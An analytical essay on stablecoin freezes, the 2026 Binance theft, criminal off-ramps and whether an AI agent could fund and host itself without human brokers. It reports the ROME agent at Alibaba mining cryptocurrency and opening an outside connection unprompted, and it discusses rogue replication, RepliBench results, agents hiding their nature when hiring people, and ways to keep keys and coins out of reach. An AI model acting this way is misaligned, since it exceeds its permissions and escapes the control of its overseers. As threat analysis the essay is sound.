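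The program that runs USDT checks the sender's address but not the recipient's, so people can still pay into a frozen wallet. The analysis firm BitOK found that 463 wallets received 65.7 million USDT after they were blacklisted, according to the Turkish report COINTURK's *Tether, dondurulan USDT'lerin 1,28 milyar dolarını yeniden ihraç etti*. Some of the payers may never have checked the blacklist.

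Tether freezes wallets at the request of police, often before any court case has begun, and since December 2023 its policy has been to freeze wallets on the US sanctions list. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal, explains that Tether also freezes wallets based on its own analysis of the blockchain. A holder may therefore get no warning and have no court order to appeal against.

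Tether can lift a freeze, or destroy the frozen tokens and issue new ones to whoever owned them before the crime. The owner has to prove ownership, which can take months or years when several countries are involved. COINTURK also reports that Tether's lawyers have discussed fees of up to 20% for reissuing coins in some cases. Tether says the fees help pay for the legal work.

### How much the issuers have frozen

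In November 2026 Tether said it had frozen more than 7 billion USDT in total and reissued 1.28 billion to victims and law enforcement. Earlier in the year it had put the total at about $4.2 billion, according to ForkLog. Roughly half of the increase came from the October theft from the exchange Binance.

Tether's blacklist is public, so outsiders can check part of this. Unlock Blockchain reports that BlockSec, a blockchain security firm, counted the addresses Tether blacklisted on Ethereum and Tron in 2025. BitOK covered the same two blockchains from May 2024 to May 2026.

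| Who counted | Period | USDT frozen | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | All years to November 2026 | Over $7 billion | $1.28 billion reissued |
| BlockSec | 2025 | $1.26 billion, at 4,163 addresses | $698 million destroyed; 3.6% of addresses released |
| BitOK | May 2024 to May 2026 | $1.89 billion | On Ethereum, 19% of the first year's amount released and 1.2% of the second year's |

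The independent totals are lower partly because they cover shorter periods and end before the Binance theft, but that may not explain the whole gap. If BitOK is right, either Tether froze about $3.5 billion before May 2024 or between May and October 2026, or its total includes coins that BitOK would not count. Both sets of figures indicate that freezes are rarely temporary, though the independent ones are easier to trust.

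Most holders of criminal coins probably still face little risk of a freeze. TRM Labs estimated illicit cryptocurrency flows at $158 billion in 2025, a figure that Greytak and Burkhart cite as a rough guide. The $1.26 billion that BlockSec counted is less than 1% of that. The comparison is crude, because the same coins can appear in the flows several times and many of them were not USDT. The risk is far higher for someone who has just robbed a large exchange, because the exchange will notice within minutes and tell the issuers which addresses to block.

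### Forty minutes at Binance

On 29 October 2026 hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames North Korea. The hackers emptied wallets on ten blockchains and moved most of the money in about 20 minutes, according to CNA's *Binance freezes assets after US$6.3 billion heist, crypto industry's biggest*. Tether froze nearly $1.57 billion. Circle, which issues the second-largest dollar stablecoin, froze more than $800 million, and Ripple, a smaller issuer, froze roughly $200 million.

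Tether says it acted within 30 minutes. According to TRM Labs, Tether and Circle made the first large freezes about 40 minutes after the main part of the theft on Ethereum began. Tether and TRM Labs may have counted from different moments. The hackers knew freezes were coming, and within half an hour they were swapping stablecoins for ether and other coins that no issuer can freeze.

They had to buy so fast that they drove up the prices they paid. Many decentralised exchanges set prices by formula, and a simple version keeps the product of a pool's two balances constant. If a pool holds *U* in USDT and a buyer adds *s*, he pays an average of (1 + *s*/*U*) times the starting price and raises the price to (1 + *s*/*U*)² times its starting level. Someone who spends $10 million in a pool with $100 million of USDT therefore pays an average of 10% more than the starting price, and the next buyer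 faces a price 21% above it. Other traders normally bring the price back down within seconds by selling into the pool, but many of them had money stuck at Binance, which had stopped withdrawals.

The hackers paid about $2,657 on average for ether that cost roughly $2,300 elsewhere, according to a trader whose firm sold it to them. The Straits Times' *Frantic Binance hackers created windfall for crypto traders* (2026) also reports that they spent about $234 million in USDT on TRX, the coin of the Tron blockchain, at around 11% above the market price. When they sold $48 million of Ripple's stablecoin in a trading pool with little liquidity, its price briefly fell to 81 cents. Bitquery, a data firm, estimates that bad prices cost them $119 million in all, and that traders and automated programs captured about half of it.

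The hackers got bad prices, but accepting them was not necessarily a mistake. A hacker who paid $2,657 for $2,300 worth of ether lost about 13% of his money. He would have expected to lose more by keeping the USDT if he thought the chance of a freeze was above 13%, and the hackers must have thought it was much higher.

### Coins without an issuer

Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, and their networks keep the balances, so no company has a key that can block them. After the freezes, the Binance hackers still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion, according to TRM Labs' analysis in Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft*.

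But they can't be sure what those coins will be worth next year. A 10% fall in both prices would cost them $240 million, twice what they lost through hurried swaps. Ether fell more than 3% in Asian trading after the theft, and *North Korean hackers pull off the biggest heist of all time* (Morris, 2025) reported that the ether stolen from Bybit in 2025 had also lost value within days. Prices can rise too, and Lichtenstein's unsold bitcoin gained enormously. A holder who can wait for years may not mind the swings, but someone with bills to pay is in a weaker position. If he has $120,000 in ether and spends $10,000 a month, the money lasts a year at a steady price, but only about eight months if the price falls by 30% at the start.

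Many thieves keep their proceeds in cryptocurrency. The Bybit hackers had converted 86% of the stolen ether to bitcoin within a month, the Wilson Center reports. The hackers who took about $285 million from the trading platform Drift in April 2026 transferred the proceeds to Ethereum and had not moved them again when TRM Labs published *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026*. They may have been waiting for attention to fade, or for a buyer.

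A coin without an issuer can still be frozen on some networks. Arbitrum, a separate network that records its results on Ethereum, has a security council with emergency powers. The council froze 8,426 ether, worth about $19 million, after the Binance theft. In April 2026, a freeze on the same network caught $75 million from another North Korean theft. Police can also seize coins if they obtain the private key. The fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin in 2021, and American authorities later recovered 63.7 of them.

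An issuer can also help the holder. After sanctions hit wallets holding A7A5, a stablecoin backed by the Russian government, its operators destroyed $400 million worth of tokens and issued the same amount to new wallets, according to *National Security Advisory*, a compilation of published reports by US Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff. The operators used the same powers that Tether uses against thieves. The drawback for holders is that fewer people want a token that exposes them to sanctions.

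### Suppliers who take coins

North Korea has bought and sold some things without converting cryptocurrency. After the Binance theft, though, TRM's head of policy, Ari Redbord, said the attackers would have to move the funds "off the blockchain" to use them, and he is probably right about most of the money.

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that North Korean officials had used stablecoins in deals for military equipment and for raw materials such as copper, which is used in munitions. The finding, quoted in The Star's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025), refers to the "sale and transfer" of these goods, so North Korea may have sold some of them and received stablecoins in return. Since at least 2023, a state body called the 221 General Bureau and other officials have tried to go beyond stealing cryptocurrency and also use it as ordinary payment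 for goods and services, according to Protos' *Crypto has become Kim Jong-Un’s lifeline*.

Paying suppliers in stablecoins has evidently not removed the need for brokers, even for a state with as much to spend as North Korea. The same monitoring team says the country still relies on helpers in China, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere to turn stolen coins into fiat money, partly to pay for procurement (WorldECR, 2025). The FBI likewise expected the Bybit hackers to convert the proceeds to fiat money eventually (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). In January 2026 the US State Department followed up the team's findings and said North Korea had stolen another $400 million in three months, which brought the total for 2025 to more than $2 billion (Global Sanctions, *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report*, 2026).

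Drug producers can often pay for chemicals in cryptocurrency. Investigators approached more than 120 Chinese makers of the compounds used in fentanyl, and 97% offered to take cryptocurrency, according to the Warren advisory. That figure measures only willingness, and these suppliers may still do most of their business through banks. The advisory also says buyers have sent millions of dollars to wallets that such manufacturers own. Greytak and Burkhart cite a much larger figure from FinCEN, about $1.4 billion in suspicious cryptocurrency transactions in 2024 with possible links to fentanyl. That total is based on reports of suspicious activity and covers more than chemicals, so it doesn't show how much the manufacturers received.

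Armed groups and sanctioned buyers also pay this way. The advisory describes Houthi-linked groups in Yemen that sent over $900 million to high-risk and sanctioned parties, including a Russian broker who dealt in equipment for military drones. The payments may not all have been for goods. Russian companies have used USDT to buy parts for drones and other equipment that sanctions bar them from buying. Their banks can't easily pay a foreign supplier in dollars, so both sides may prefer USDT even if the supplier has to sell it later.

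Within the scam economy, cryptocurrency works almost like an ordinary currency. A fraudster can use USDT to pay vendors on a guarantee platform without going through a bank, and the vendors can then spend it with each other.

Wages are less well documented. According to the advisory, Russian intelligence officers have used cryptocurrency to recruit Ukrainian minors to deliver packages in preparation for arson, so some people do accept it for small jobs. Scam compounds hold many trafficked workers, who may be paid little or nothing. A worker paid in USDT who wants to send money home will usually have to find an off-ramp, or his family will.

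### What coins can buy

Outside the criminal economy, it matters whether the seller delivers online or deals with a person at an address. The table is a rough guide to how people usually sell these things, not a survey.

| Purchase | Do sellers take coins? | What the buyer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data and software | Often | A way to tell whether the goods are real |
| Hosting and computing | Some companies do | An account, and at some companies proof of identity |
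| Freelance work done remotely | Some workers do | Someone willing to convert the pay himself |
| Hardware | Some dealers do | A delivery address and someone to install it |
| Salaried staff | Rarely for the whole salary | An employer who can sign contracts and withhold tax |
| Rent | Rarely | A tenant who can sign a lease |
| Electricity from the grid | Rarely | A customer with a meter at an address |

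Few landlords or electricity companies take cryptocurrency, but a buyer can use it to pay for buildings and electricity indirectly by renting a server. The price includes the machine, its power, the space it occupies and the wages of the technician who repairs it. The hosting company holds the lease and the electricity contract, so the customer does not need his own.

Indirect payment has limits. A customer can buy his own hardware with coins from some dealers, but he then needs premises to house it, which again means a lease and an electricity meter. If he rents a server instead, the hosting company can switch it off, read what it can of his activity or hand over its records to the police.

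### The supplier still has bills to pay

The hosting company has to pay its staff, landlord, power company and tax office in fiat money, so when a customer pays in USDT, someone else has to convert it.

How much the company must convert depends on its other customers. If its fiat income is *F* and its fiat costs are *K*, it has to convert coins worth *K* − *F*, or none if *F* is larger. Suppose a company takes in $1 million a month and has fiat costs of $900,000.

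| Share of income paid in coins | Fiat income | Coins the company must convert |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $980,000 | None |
| 50% | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| 100% | $0 | $900,000 |

With only 2% of its income in coins, the company can pay all its bills from its other customers' payments and keep the coins as savings or profit. This resembles the offsetting that underground bankers do, because the customers who pay in fiat in effect supply the cash. A single buyer paying in coins may therefore cause no conversion, but a large number of such buyers would lead the company to convert some of its coins.

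The company could pass the coins on to suppliers who accept them. If each recipient could spend 30% of the coins it received and had to convert the rest, the company would pass on 30,000 of 100,000 USDT, its suppliers 9,000 and their suppliers 2,700. The 30% is a guess, and the share is surely much lower for a business that spends most of its money on power and salaries. Vendors on a guarantee platform can keep coins circulating for longer because they buy from each other.

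The drug trade shows signs of this shift. ICIJ found that money from a ring of Chinese traffickers in fentanyl and other drugs flowed into accounts at a large exchange. The traffickers' customers had paid in cryptocurrency, so they didn't need to convert it to cash for that purchase. Whoever owned the accounts could convert the money later, under their own name or a mule's.

Many lawful businesses that accept cryptocurrency never hold it. They use a payment processor, which takes the coins from the customer and pays the merchant in fiat money for a fee. The merchant receives an ordinary bank deposit, while the processor has to sell the coins, usually through an exchange or an OTC desk that will ask about them. Cards loaded with cryptocurrency work in much the same way. They are also off-ramps, and the companies that run them normally have to identify the cardholder.

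### When the supplier asks questions

Criminal coins are easiest to spend when the supplier does not check where they came from, delivers immediately and bears any later loss. Someone who sells copies of a database can do all of this. If Tether freezes the payment a week later, the seller loses the income from that sale but still has the database and can sell it again.

The supplier's costs make a large difference. Suppose he charges a price *P*, his costs are a share *k* of it, and there is a chance *q* that he loses the coins before he can use them. His expected profit is

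*P* × (1 − *q* − *k*).

A supplier who accepts tainted coins makes money on average only if *q*, the chance of a freeze, is below 1 − *k*, where *k* is his costs as a share of the price. A data seller with costs of 5% could accept even a 50% chance of a freeze. A hosting company with costs of 90% can't accept a chance above 10%, and a dealer who earns 3% on computer hardware has to be nearly certain that the coins are good. Suppliers whose products cost little to produce can therefore most easily ignore where coins came from. Makers of drug precursors may be in a similar position if their margins are high.

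Issuers can freeze the wallets of people who had nothing to do with a crime. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) reports that some of the wallets frozen after the Binance theft did not belong to the hackers. A lawful merchant who hears about such cases has good reason to screen payments himself or have a processor do it. If the screening finds a link to a theft, the buyer faces the same questions an exchange would ask, but from a company that may have less experience asking them.

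Some suppliers have to ask who their customers are and where the money came from, such as the solicitors who handle house purchases in Britain. Employers need to know for tax purposes whom they are paying, and landlords often want to know who will live in the property. Sellers of data or small amounts of hosting usually have no comparable duty, although they can still commit a crime by accepting money they know is criminal.

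The buyer's risk also depends on how long a purchase takes to deliver. A buyer who has downloaded a file can keep it even if investigators identify his coins the next day. But if he has paid for a year of hosting and the processor or the exchange rejects the coins in the second month, the hosting company can demand another payment or cancel the contract, and he may lose everything he was running on its machines.

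## Whether an AI system could do without human brokers

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan tasks and carry them out with tools such as a web browser. If an agent paid for its own hosting in cryptocurrency, a rejected payment could shut it down. Whether it would need human brokers involves three separate questions. Could it operate without anyone converting coins into fiat money? Could it avoid hiring a broker itself? Could it avoid using a broker who knows that the client is a program?

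The answers depend on how the agent pays.

| How the agent pays | Does someone convert the coins? | Does the agent hire that person? | Does that person know it is an AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays a host that keeps the coins | No | No | Nobody converts |
| It pays a host that sells the coins | Yes | No | Probably not |
| It asks an OTC broker to pay a supplier | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |
| It uses a partner's name and bank account | Yes | Yes | Probably |

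An AI system would find it hardest to avoid conversion altogether, which works only for purchases small enough that the seller can keep the coins. It could much more easily avoid hiring a broker, because hosting companies and payment processors sell coins as part of their own business. It would be easier still to use a broker who doesn't know the client is an AI, since many brokers deal by message with clients they never meet.

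How an AI system depends on human brokers matters to governments. If a person always converts the coins, investigators can in principle trace the coins to that person. If the system has to hire a broker, the broker can refuse, cheat it or report it. And if the broker has to know that the client is an AI, the system can't cash out until a person decides to help it.

The hardest case is a purely digital actor with no body, legal identity or human accomplice. The argument that it could do without a broker assumes that it can hold a private key, that somebody sells what it needs for coins, that those sellers will deal with it, and that it can keep its coins until it spends them.

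### Holding a key on somebody else's computer

A program can create a wallet and spend from it as easily as a person can, because a blockchain network checks only the signature. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) base much of their case in *Self-Sovereign Agent* on this. They define a self-sovereign agent as one that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending resources without ongoing human participation. They think such agents are possible in the near term, although no complete example exists yet.

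An AI agent may not be able to keep its wallet key secret. The key has to be on a computer when the agent uses it, and a purely digital agent has only rented or stolen machines, so whoever runs them may be able to copy the key. A person, by contrast, can write a key on paper and hide it.

Qu and colleagues expect an advanced agent to treat each machine as disposable and copy itself to others. It can keep running if it starts new copies faster than hosts and police shut down the old ones. However, copying the key to its coins along with itself makes theft more likely. If each host independently has a 2% chance per year of stealing the key, putting the full key on 20 hosts instead of one raises the yearly risk of theft from 2% to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The agent could instead require several hosts to sign together, but it might then lose access to its coins if enough of them shut it down.

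So an AI system can hold a key, though less securely than a careful person can.

### What it needs to buy and what it can earn

Qu and colleagues point to language-model services and cloud companies that already take cryptocurrency. For an agent to pay its own way, its expected revenue *R* over some period has to cover its costs:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(inference) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries).

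Inference costs come from running the language model, and retry costs come from failed attempts. The cited figure, which comes from a developer, is about one dollar an hour for running an agent on its model in some configurations, or $168 a week and $8,760 a year if the agent runs continuously. This figure is favourable, and an agent that rented machines to run its own model would probably pay much more.

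Earning the money is harder. One builder reported that his agent made about $200 in a week by writing more than 2,000 blog posts. That would just cover a week's expenses at a dollar an hour, but a platform paid for the posts, presumably into an account the builder had opened. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on real freelance projects, leading agents completed as little as 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. Newer models may well do better.

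Qu and colleagues reply that an agent doesn't need to be good at everything. It could survive on one profitable niche, or earn enough in good months to cover bad ones. That is true, but anyone can run the same kind of agent, and an owner with a bank account can sell to customers who would never pay in cryptocurrency. If a niche is profitable at a dollar an hour, owners of ordinary agents can enter it and push prices down. A purely digital actor would have to find work that those owners can't or won't do, which may be one reason to expect it to turn to crime.

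An agent could also take what it needs without buying it. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes an incident at Alibaba that came close to this. While a team there was training a coding agent called ROME, the company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attack, but then checked its training records and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

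The agent had diverted some of the team's processors to cryptocurrency mining, which earns new coins by performing calculations for a blockchain network. Nobody had asked it to, and its tasks didn't require it. In another episode, it opened a connection from the company's cloud to an outside computer, which could have let traffic bypass the firewall.

Mined coins don't come from a victim, and they have no earlier transactions that tracing software could link to a theft. Someone still has to pay for the mining in fiat money, and in this case Alibaba bought the processors and the electricity. The team does not identify a wallet or say that the agent earned anything, so the incident is evidence that an agent may try to obtain coins unprompted, but not that it can keep or spend them.

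### Sellers that don't ask who is buying

x402 is a payment protocol that lets a program buy from a web service without the name, account and card that many sellers want from a customer. When the program requests something from a paid service, the server replies with a price. The program signs a permission to transfer that amount in a stablecoin, and a company called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee. The buyer needs a funded wallet but no account with the seller.

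*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million payments made with the x402 protocol over 280 days on Base, the blockchain it mainly studied. The payments were worth $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. The network fees for all of them came to only about $356,000. Facilitators cover these fees, so anyone can inflate the count almost for free by paying themselves, and it may therefore overstate real use.

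The usual signs of fake trading are little help here, because a genuine agent also makes small, identical payments at regular intervals. Ling and colleagues therefore grouped wallets, mainly by who had funded them, and checked whether the money reached anyone outside the group that sent it.

| What the trace shows | Share of payments |
|---|---|
| Payer and recipient are the same wallet, or the money stays in a closed loop | 21.2% |
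| Payer and recipient belong to one group of linked wallets | 63.8% |
| The recipient is outside any group linked to the payer | 15.0% |

Self-payments and closed loops account for 54% of the value, so at most $20.3 million could be independent trade. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name. The true amount of independent trade could be anywhere between these two figures. The middle row may also include some real customers, because a company that holds wallets for many agents often funds them all from one treasury.

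Other estimates of the real trade are close to the upper figure. Visa and the data firm Artemis put adjusted volume at $19 million, with about 4,000 wallets accounting for some 90% of it, according to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for TRM Labs, started from $52.7 million on three blockchains since May 2025 and was left with $25.6 million after removing self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers.

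Even real trade may not involve an AI agent. A scheduled script leaves the same record as an agent, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that the blockchain doesn't distinguish an x402 payment from any other authorised transfer of the same stablecoin. Hodge used two tests to estimate how much of the $25.6 million came from agents. The loose test accepts any wallet that makes small payments of varying size through a facilitator. The strict test also requires activity over several months, and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the total passed, or roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million.

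Hodge estimates that agents spend $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which fits the strict test. At a dollar an hour each, this would keep seven to fifteen agents running continuously. He acknowledges that the strict test may miss agents that buy the same thing repeatedly. The true amount could therefore be several times higher and still be small.

Sellers earn little as well. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 listings for services on Base, with only 811 different recipients among them. Of these, 624 had received a payment, and the median lifetime revenue of those 624 was $3.96, enough to run an agent for about four hours.

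These measurements support the premise that some sellers will deal with software that doesn't identify itself. They can't show that any of this software acted independently, because a payment doesn't reveal who set up or first funded the wallet.

### Who supplied the first money

The humans involved are easier to identify in trials with a known operator. The best documented trial is a small shop that an AI agent called Claudius ran in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius quickly found suppliers of unusual goods, but Anthropic concluded that it made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, which used newer models, better stock records and a rule that Claudius must check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business added machines in New York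 and London.

Claudius still depended heavily on people. It had no payment interface, so a human checked every purchase, and people delivered the goods and stocked the shelves. Claudius could create payment links to charge customers before ordering, which reduced the risk that they would cheat it.

Circle, the stablecoin issuer, has built a demonstration agent with more financial freedom. Circle says the agent has its own wallet, pays for services through x402 and can earn money within limits set by its builder, though the company has an interest in promoting such payments. Bankless describes an open-source agent template from 2026 that buys its own computing, spends less as its balance falls and stops when the balance reaches zero. The template shows that developers can build such an agent, but not that any copy has stayed in profit.

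| Case | Account or machine | Wallet | First funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's shop | Anthropic and its partner, Andon Labs | None for purchases | Presumably the same companies |
| Circle's agent | Its builder | Set up by its builder | Presumably its builder |
| Self-funding template | Presumably whoever starts it | The agent's own | Presumably whoever starts it |
| ROME at Alibaba | Alibaba | None reported | None reported; it mined on Alibaba's processors |
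| x402 payments | Usually unknown | Often held by a company for its customers | Often a company's treasury, otherwise unknown |

If a company holds the wallet, the agent doesn't really hold its own key, since the company can refuse to sign. If a person gave the agent $100 to start, that matters less over time, because an agent that earned more than it spent could continue without him. None of these cases shows an agent supporting itself for any length of time.

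### Tests of obtaining money and computers

Researchers began studying this possibility when AI agents still had little ability to carry it out. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described a threat from future systems that it called rogue replication. AI agents would obtain money and computing power and run growing numbers of copies of themselves outside human control. The UK AI Security Institute then built RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the separate skills an agent would need to do this.

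The 20 tests include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing a financial service's identity checks. On 11 of them, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them.

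The models did best in the two areas that matter most for paying suppliers, which supports the argument. But the tests simplify the real tasks, and the UK AI Security Institute judged that the models were unlikely to succeed outside a controlled setting. The testers also chose the goals and provided the environment.

An agent in the real world would have to complete all the stages in order without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 75%. Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, because a cloud company that catches one may look for others like it.

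The institute had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. ROME mined without being asked, but mining is different from replication, and the team did not report that the agent copied itself. Models have improved since summer 2025, so current systems would probably score higher on the same tests.

### Keeping the coins

An agent that passes all these tests can still lose its savings. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value paid through x402 was in USDC, Circle's dollar stablecoin, which Circle can freeze much as Tether freezes USDT. The agent could move to bitcoin or ether, but it would then be exposed to their price swings.

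A frozen wallet is a bigger problem for an AI system than for a person, who can hire a lawyer and prove ownership if the freeze was a mistake. No legal system recognises AI software as a person, so an AI system acting without humans has nobody to bring such a claim. Qu and colleagues regard this as a possible means of control. They suggest that governments attach legal duties to an AI agent's funds, which authorities could freeze or seize, and also keep developers and others who profit from the agent liable.

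A thief keeps his coins while he is asleep or in prison, as long as the police don't find the key. Once the last copy of an AI agent stops running, the agent can't sign transactions, and its balance stays on the blockchain unless somebody finds the key.

The agent may also give its money away. In the first phase, Claudius's customers persuaded it to sell goods at a loss, and in the second they tried to buy gold bars from it below market value. Anthropic gave it another AI agent as a manager, which approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, and they found ways to get goods for free.

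Anthropic suspects that its models made these mistakes because they were trained to be helpful. A system with different training might bargain harder, and better procedures helped in the second phase. But professional fraudsters would be much more motivated to exploit an agent than office staff who wanted free snacks.

### Money can hire people

All this assumes that the agent avoids people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a 2026 legal paper, argues instead that an agent doesn't need a body because it can hire people through online labour platforms to do anything a human can do physically, such as driving a car, moving an object or meeting somebody. On this view, the agent could hire a broker or a courier as easily as it rents a server.

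Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied a marketplace designed for AI agents to hire people. On 20 February 2026 they collected all 303 publicly displayed jobs. Customers had posted 99 of them, about a third, through channels meant for software. People can also use these channels, and agents operating a browser could have posted some of the other jobs, so the number posted by AI agents could be lower or higher than 99.

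Workers were easy to find. The jobs paid a median of $25 per worker and attracted more than 50,000 applications, with a median of 29 per job. Workers had no reliable way to tell who had hired them, because 300 of the 303 posts were labeled "human", including all 99 from the software channels. An AI system can evidently hire people on such a site without revealing that it is one.

The data are weaker evidence that agents can get physical work done. Customers had apparently filled only 295 of the 12,049 places they offered, mostly for social media tasks that workers could do from home. They priced 13 of the 303 jobs in cryptocurrency, although some customers may have paid dollar prices in cryptocurrency. Mehta and Deshkumar can't say who funded the accounts.

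A $25 errand is also not much like brokering. A broker or courier has to hold the client's money and could keep it, whereas a worker who photographs a shopfront never holds more of the client's money than his own pay, and perhaps not even that.

### A client that is easy to rob

Like an AI system, criminals can't take a broker to court if he keeps their money, so they rely on introductions, local managers and threats. A purely digital actor can't meet a broker's friends, visit his office or frighten him in person. If it hired someone to collect its debts, it would have to trust that person not to keep the money.

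An AI agent could retaliate against a broker who cheats it by leaving bad reviews or sending the broker's messages to the police. But police may already want the agent's wallets frozen, and a broker known only by a username can change it after a bad review.

Escrow and the prospect of further business both help keep a broker honest, as on the guarantee platforms. Suppose a broker keeps 3% of every payment he handles for an agent and has no deposit at stake. If he steals one payment, he loses his 3% of all later ones, so he is better off staying honest only if he expects at least 34 more payments of the same size. A deposit worth half a payment reduces that number to 17.

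Smaller payments limit how much the broker can steal at once, but his fee shrinks in proportion, so he must still expect the same number of future payments for honesty to earn him more than theft. How long he expects the client to last matters more. If an AI agent pays monthly and has a 5% chance of being shut down each month, the broker can expect only 19 more payments, and without a deposit he would earn more by stealing. An agent that hosts and police are trying to shut down is therefore a poor repeat customer, even if it intends to keep using him.

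Escrow helps more when the agent can verify the result by computer. The agent has little use for banknotes or a balance in somebody else's account, so it would more likely ask a broker to pay a hosting bill, much as North Korea's brokers paid for goods. The escrow administrators could hold the coins until the server came on, which the agent could check within seconds. Confirming that a worker had installed a machine properly would be much harder, because he could send a false photograph or return the next day and take the machine away.

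The escrow administrators could steal the money too, or lose it in a seizure, as happened to Xinbi. Workers also have reasons to distrust an anonymous employer. As a test, one of the two researchers completed a small social media job on the marketplace and sent proof, but the customer never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 jobs that customers had marked complete, 35 listed no hired worker.

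The risk of robbery probably wouldn't stop an AI system from using brokers. Online fraudsters launder billions of dollars through strangers, most of whom they never threaten in person. An agent could treat theft as an expense. If cheats take a share *q* of its payments, each dollar that arrives costs it 1/(1 − *q*) dollars, so losing one payment in five makes everything 25% more expensive. An agent could easily afford this if it had stolen its coins, but not if it had earned them at a 10% profit.

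The rival view is therefore strongest for small jobs whose results the agent can check online. It is weaker when the sums are larger and the work is harder to inspect, because each person then has more to gain by stealing and more opportunity to do it.

### One server and one data centre

Whether an AI system needs brokers depends most on how much it has to buy. The table compares three purchases. The agent's price is the dollar an hour cited by Qu and colleagues, and the other two prices are invented for illustration. The last column shows how long the Chinese-language laundering networks took to receive the same amount in 2025, at about $44 million a day.

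| Purchase | Cost | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for a year, on a model that somebody else runs | $8,760 | 17 seconds |
| One powerful server for a year, at $20 an hour | $175,200 | 6 minutes |
| One data centre | $1 billion | 23 days |

A purely digital actor needs only one host that accepts cryptocurrency to run its agent or server, and it never has to negotiate an exchange price with a broker.

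Nobody could finance a data centre this way. The buyer needs planning permission and has to sign contracts for land, a grid connection and thousands of processors. The builders and the power company want fiat money, so somebody has to convert almost the whole billion. Converting it at 10% of the networks' daily intake would take more than seven months.

A human-run company could accept the coins and convert them, but it would then be the agent's off-ramp. Even if its directors didn't know that their investor was a program, they would know that they had taken a billion dollars from somebody they had never met, and their bank would ask who it was. They could also keep the data centre for themselves, because an investor with no legal identity can't hold shares in its own name or sue for them.

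If agents earned what Hodge's estimate suggests, they would not face this problem soon. At $11,000 a month, all of them together would need more than 7,000 years to save a billion dollars. Theft is faster, and hackers took nearly $1.5 billion from Bybit in February 2025. An AI system that stole as much could pay for one server almost indefinitely, but it would need people to build anything of its own.

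An AI system could also rent computing capacity from existing operators instead of building its own. At a dollar an hour per agent, a billion dollars would run about 114,000 agents for a year. If the agents were spread over enough hosting companies, they might look like ordinary customers. But coins would then make up a large share of those companies' income, and the companies would have to sell most of them to pay for power and wages. The AI system would not have hired a broker, but the companies' staff would still have to find buyers for the coins.
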